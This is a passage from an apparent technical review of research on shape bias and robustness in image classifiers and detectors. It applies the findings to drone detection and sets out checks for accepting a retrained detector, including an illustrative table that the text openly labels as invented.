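Researchers are interested in retraining largely because they hope a network with more shape bias will cope better with noise, weather and unfamiliar scenes. The evidence conflicts, and most of it comes from image classifiers.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report the largest gains in shape bias, in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They trained classifiers on images altered to imitate how human sight matures. Early in training, the images imitated blurred, grey vision with low contrast sensitivity, and by the end they were normal. To imitate low contrast sensitivity, they split each image into its component waves and deleted the weak ones. A standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the new training raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%, and the strongest version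 raised shape bias to 0.90, close to that of human adults.

The benefit also appeared on tests other than the usual shape score. On pictures of scenes arranged to form a larger shape, the ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of cases after ordinary training, 14.3% after training on restyled images and 36.2% after the strongest developmental training. A balanced version was about twice as accurate as the standard network under severe noise, blur and bad weather.

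The contrast changes mattered most. Training with them alone produced a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. Lu and colleagues explain that strong waves carry an object's overall layout, while weak ones mostly carry texture.

That explanation may not hold for small targets. In a 640×640 image with a mean brightness of 120, the strongest frequency component is the mean itself, at 120 × 409,600, or about 49 million. A drone that covers 64 pixels and differs from the sky by 30 levels adds at most 1,920 to any component, or about 0.004% of the maximum. Lu and colleagues tried initial cutoffs from 0.005% to 0.04% of the maximum, so in a blank sky their method would delete the drone from the early training images but leave its label in place. Anyone adapting the method would have to make sure the targets remain in the images, perhaps by processing small crops.

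In *DG-DETR*, Hwang, Han and Jeon (2025) trained RT-DETR, a transformer object detector, on street scenes in daytime sunshine and tested it in other conditions. Their method randomly changes the brightness and contrast of the smooth part of the early feature maps and leaves the fine part, which they associate with shape, unchanged. It also removes some style information when the detector chooses candidate objects. The table gives mAP@50 and includes a simpler method that makes the random changes without separating smooth from fine.

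| Condition | RT-DETR | Random changes only | DG-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear night | 43.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Rain at dusk | 37.5% | 42.2% | 42.1% |
| Rain at night | 17.7% | 23.9% | 25.6% |
| Fog by day | 36.1% | 36.2% | 38.5% |

DG-DETR improved on the original in every condition. But in rain, the simpler method accounted for most or all of the gain, so variety in training may have mattered more than protecting shape. Hwang and colleagues wanted to increase shape bias but did not measure it.

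Researchers also disagree about which part of an image carries shape. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, assume that the smooth part carries shape and the fine part carries texture, the reverse of the assumption behind DG-DETR. They trained a small classifier to respond similarly to images with and without fine detail, and its mean accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 68.3% to 68.6%. They did not measure shape bias either.

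*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence against a causal link between shape bias and robustness. Earlier work had found that training on images restyled as paintings increased both. But restyling makes texture unreliable and gives the network far more varied images, so either could explain the robustness. To separate these effects, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on edge maps, which remove texture without adding variety of style.

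Of 400 images with conflicting cues, the network classified 63 by shape after ordinary training, 144 after training on restyled images and 155 after training on edge maps. Edge maps raised shape bias at least as much as restyling, but only restyling consistently improved robustness. Restyled edge maps produced the highest shape bias. The researchers had to blend the natural photographs back in to get the best robustness, and this greatly reduced shape bias. They conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is a by-product.

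They also found that adjusting only the scale and offset of a trained network's normalised features raised its shape bias considerably. Ordinary training had evidently produced shape features but given them little weight. A drone detector that relies on contrast might likewise need less retraining than its behaviour suggests.

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, compared 39 kinds of image alteration by training a ResNet-50 with each. Networks with more shape bias tended to do better on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but worse on noise and blur. The link between shape bias and the style tests is partly circular, because those tests include the images used to score shape bias. Darkening the images was the most useful alteration overall.

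The score can also make the wrong training method look better. Kim and colleagues found that on the usual conflict images, adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist tiny pixel changes meant to fool it, appeared to increase shape preference more than training designed to teach shape. On their own test, adversarial training had no significant effect.

Shape bias can hurt performance when shape doesn't distinguish the classes. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary classifier with a shape-biased one, retraining only the last layer of each. The shape-biased network was 3.1 points better on sketches but 26.5 points worse on dog breeds. They propose choosing between the two by measuring how little an image changes when software smooths away its texture. An image of a dot in a blank sky would hardly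 change, so choosing this way would mean using a shape-biased network for a target with no visible shape.

Variety in the training images does not alone explain why developmental training increases shape bias. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the same range of degraded images, shape bias was lower. That comparison concerned shape bias, though, and the robustness could still come from the degraded images themselves.

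A drone developer can include a similar control by training one detector on the polarity-randomised set and a second on a set with equally large random brightness changes applied to the whole image, so that dark drones stay darker than the sky. If both detectors perform better in fog, the added variety is probably the reason. If only the first does, breaking the link between darkness and drones helped.

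### Accepting a repair

After retraining, a detector may still rely on contrast even if it scores higher on a benchmark or reports fewer blobs. It may report fewer blobs because it has begun to use context. Suppose a developer adds birds and scrambled drones to the training images but places them all low over trees, while the intact drones fly in open sky. The detector can then reject the look-alikes by their surroundings.

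To check for this, the tester puts drones and blobs in both kinds of place, with the same contrast and similar nearby clutter. The detection rates below are invented.

| Object | Detector | In drone surroundings | In look-alike surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Before retraining | 90% | 86% |
| Blob | Before retraining | 85% | 82% |
| Drone | After retraining | 90% | 34% |
| Blob | After retraining | 71% | 9% |

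After the repair, the detector reports only 9% of blobs over trees, down from 82%, but it still reports 71% of blobs in open sky and now misses two-thirds of the drones over trees. A tester who placed blobs only over trees would see just the improvement and accept the repair. Changing the surroundings from open sky to trees lowers the reporting rate by 56 to 62 percentage points, while replacing a drone with a blob lowers it by only 19 to 25. The developer should retrain with drones and look-alikes appearing equally often in the same positions.

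A reasonable standard for accepting a retrained detector has three parts. At the same false-alarm rate, its benchmark score should not fall. Its blob and scrambled-drone results should improve for every seed, on stimuli not used in training. Moving a drone to look-alike surroundings should lower performance by no more than 20 points, the limit in the earlier decision rule.

The tester should also try drone models that were not in the training data. Zhang and Mazurowski found that networks trained on a single shape lost accuracy quickly when that shape was distorted, and that training on varied shapes made them more tolerant of distortion.
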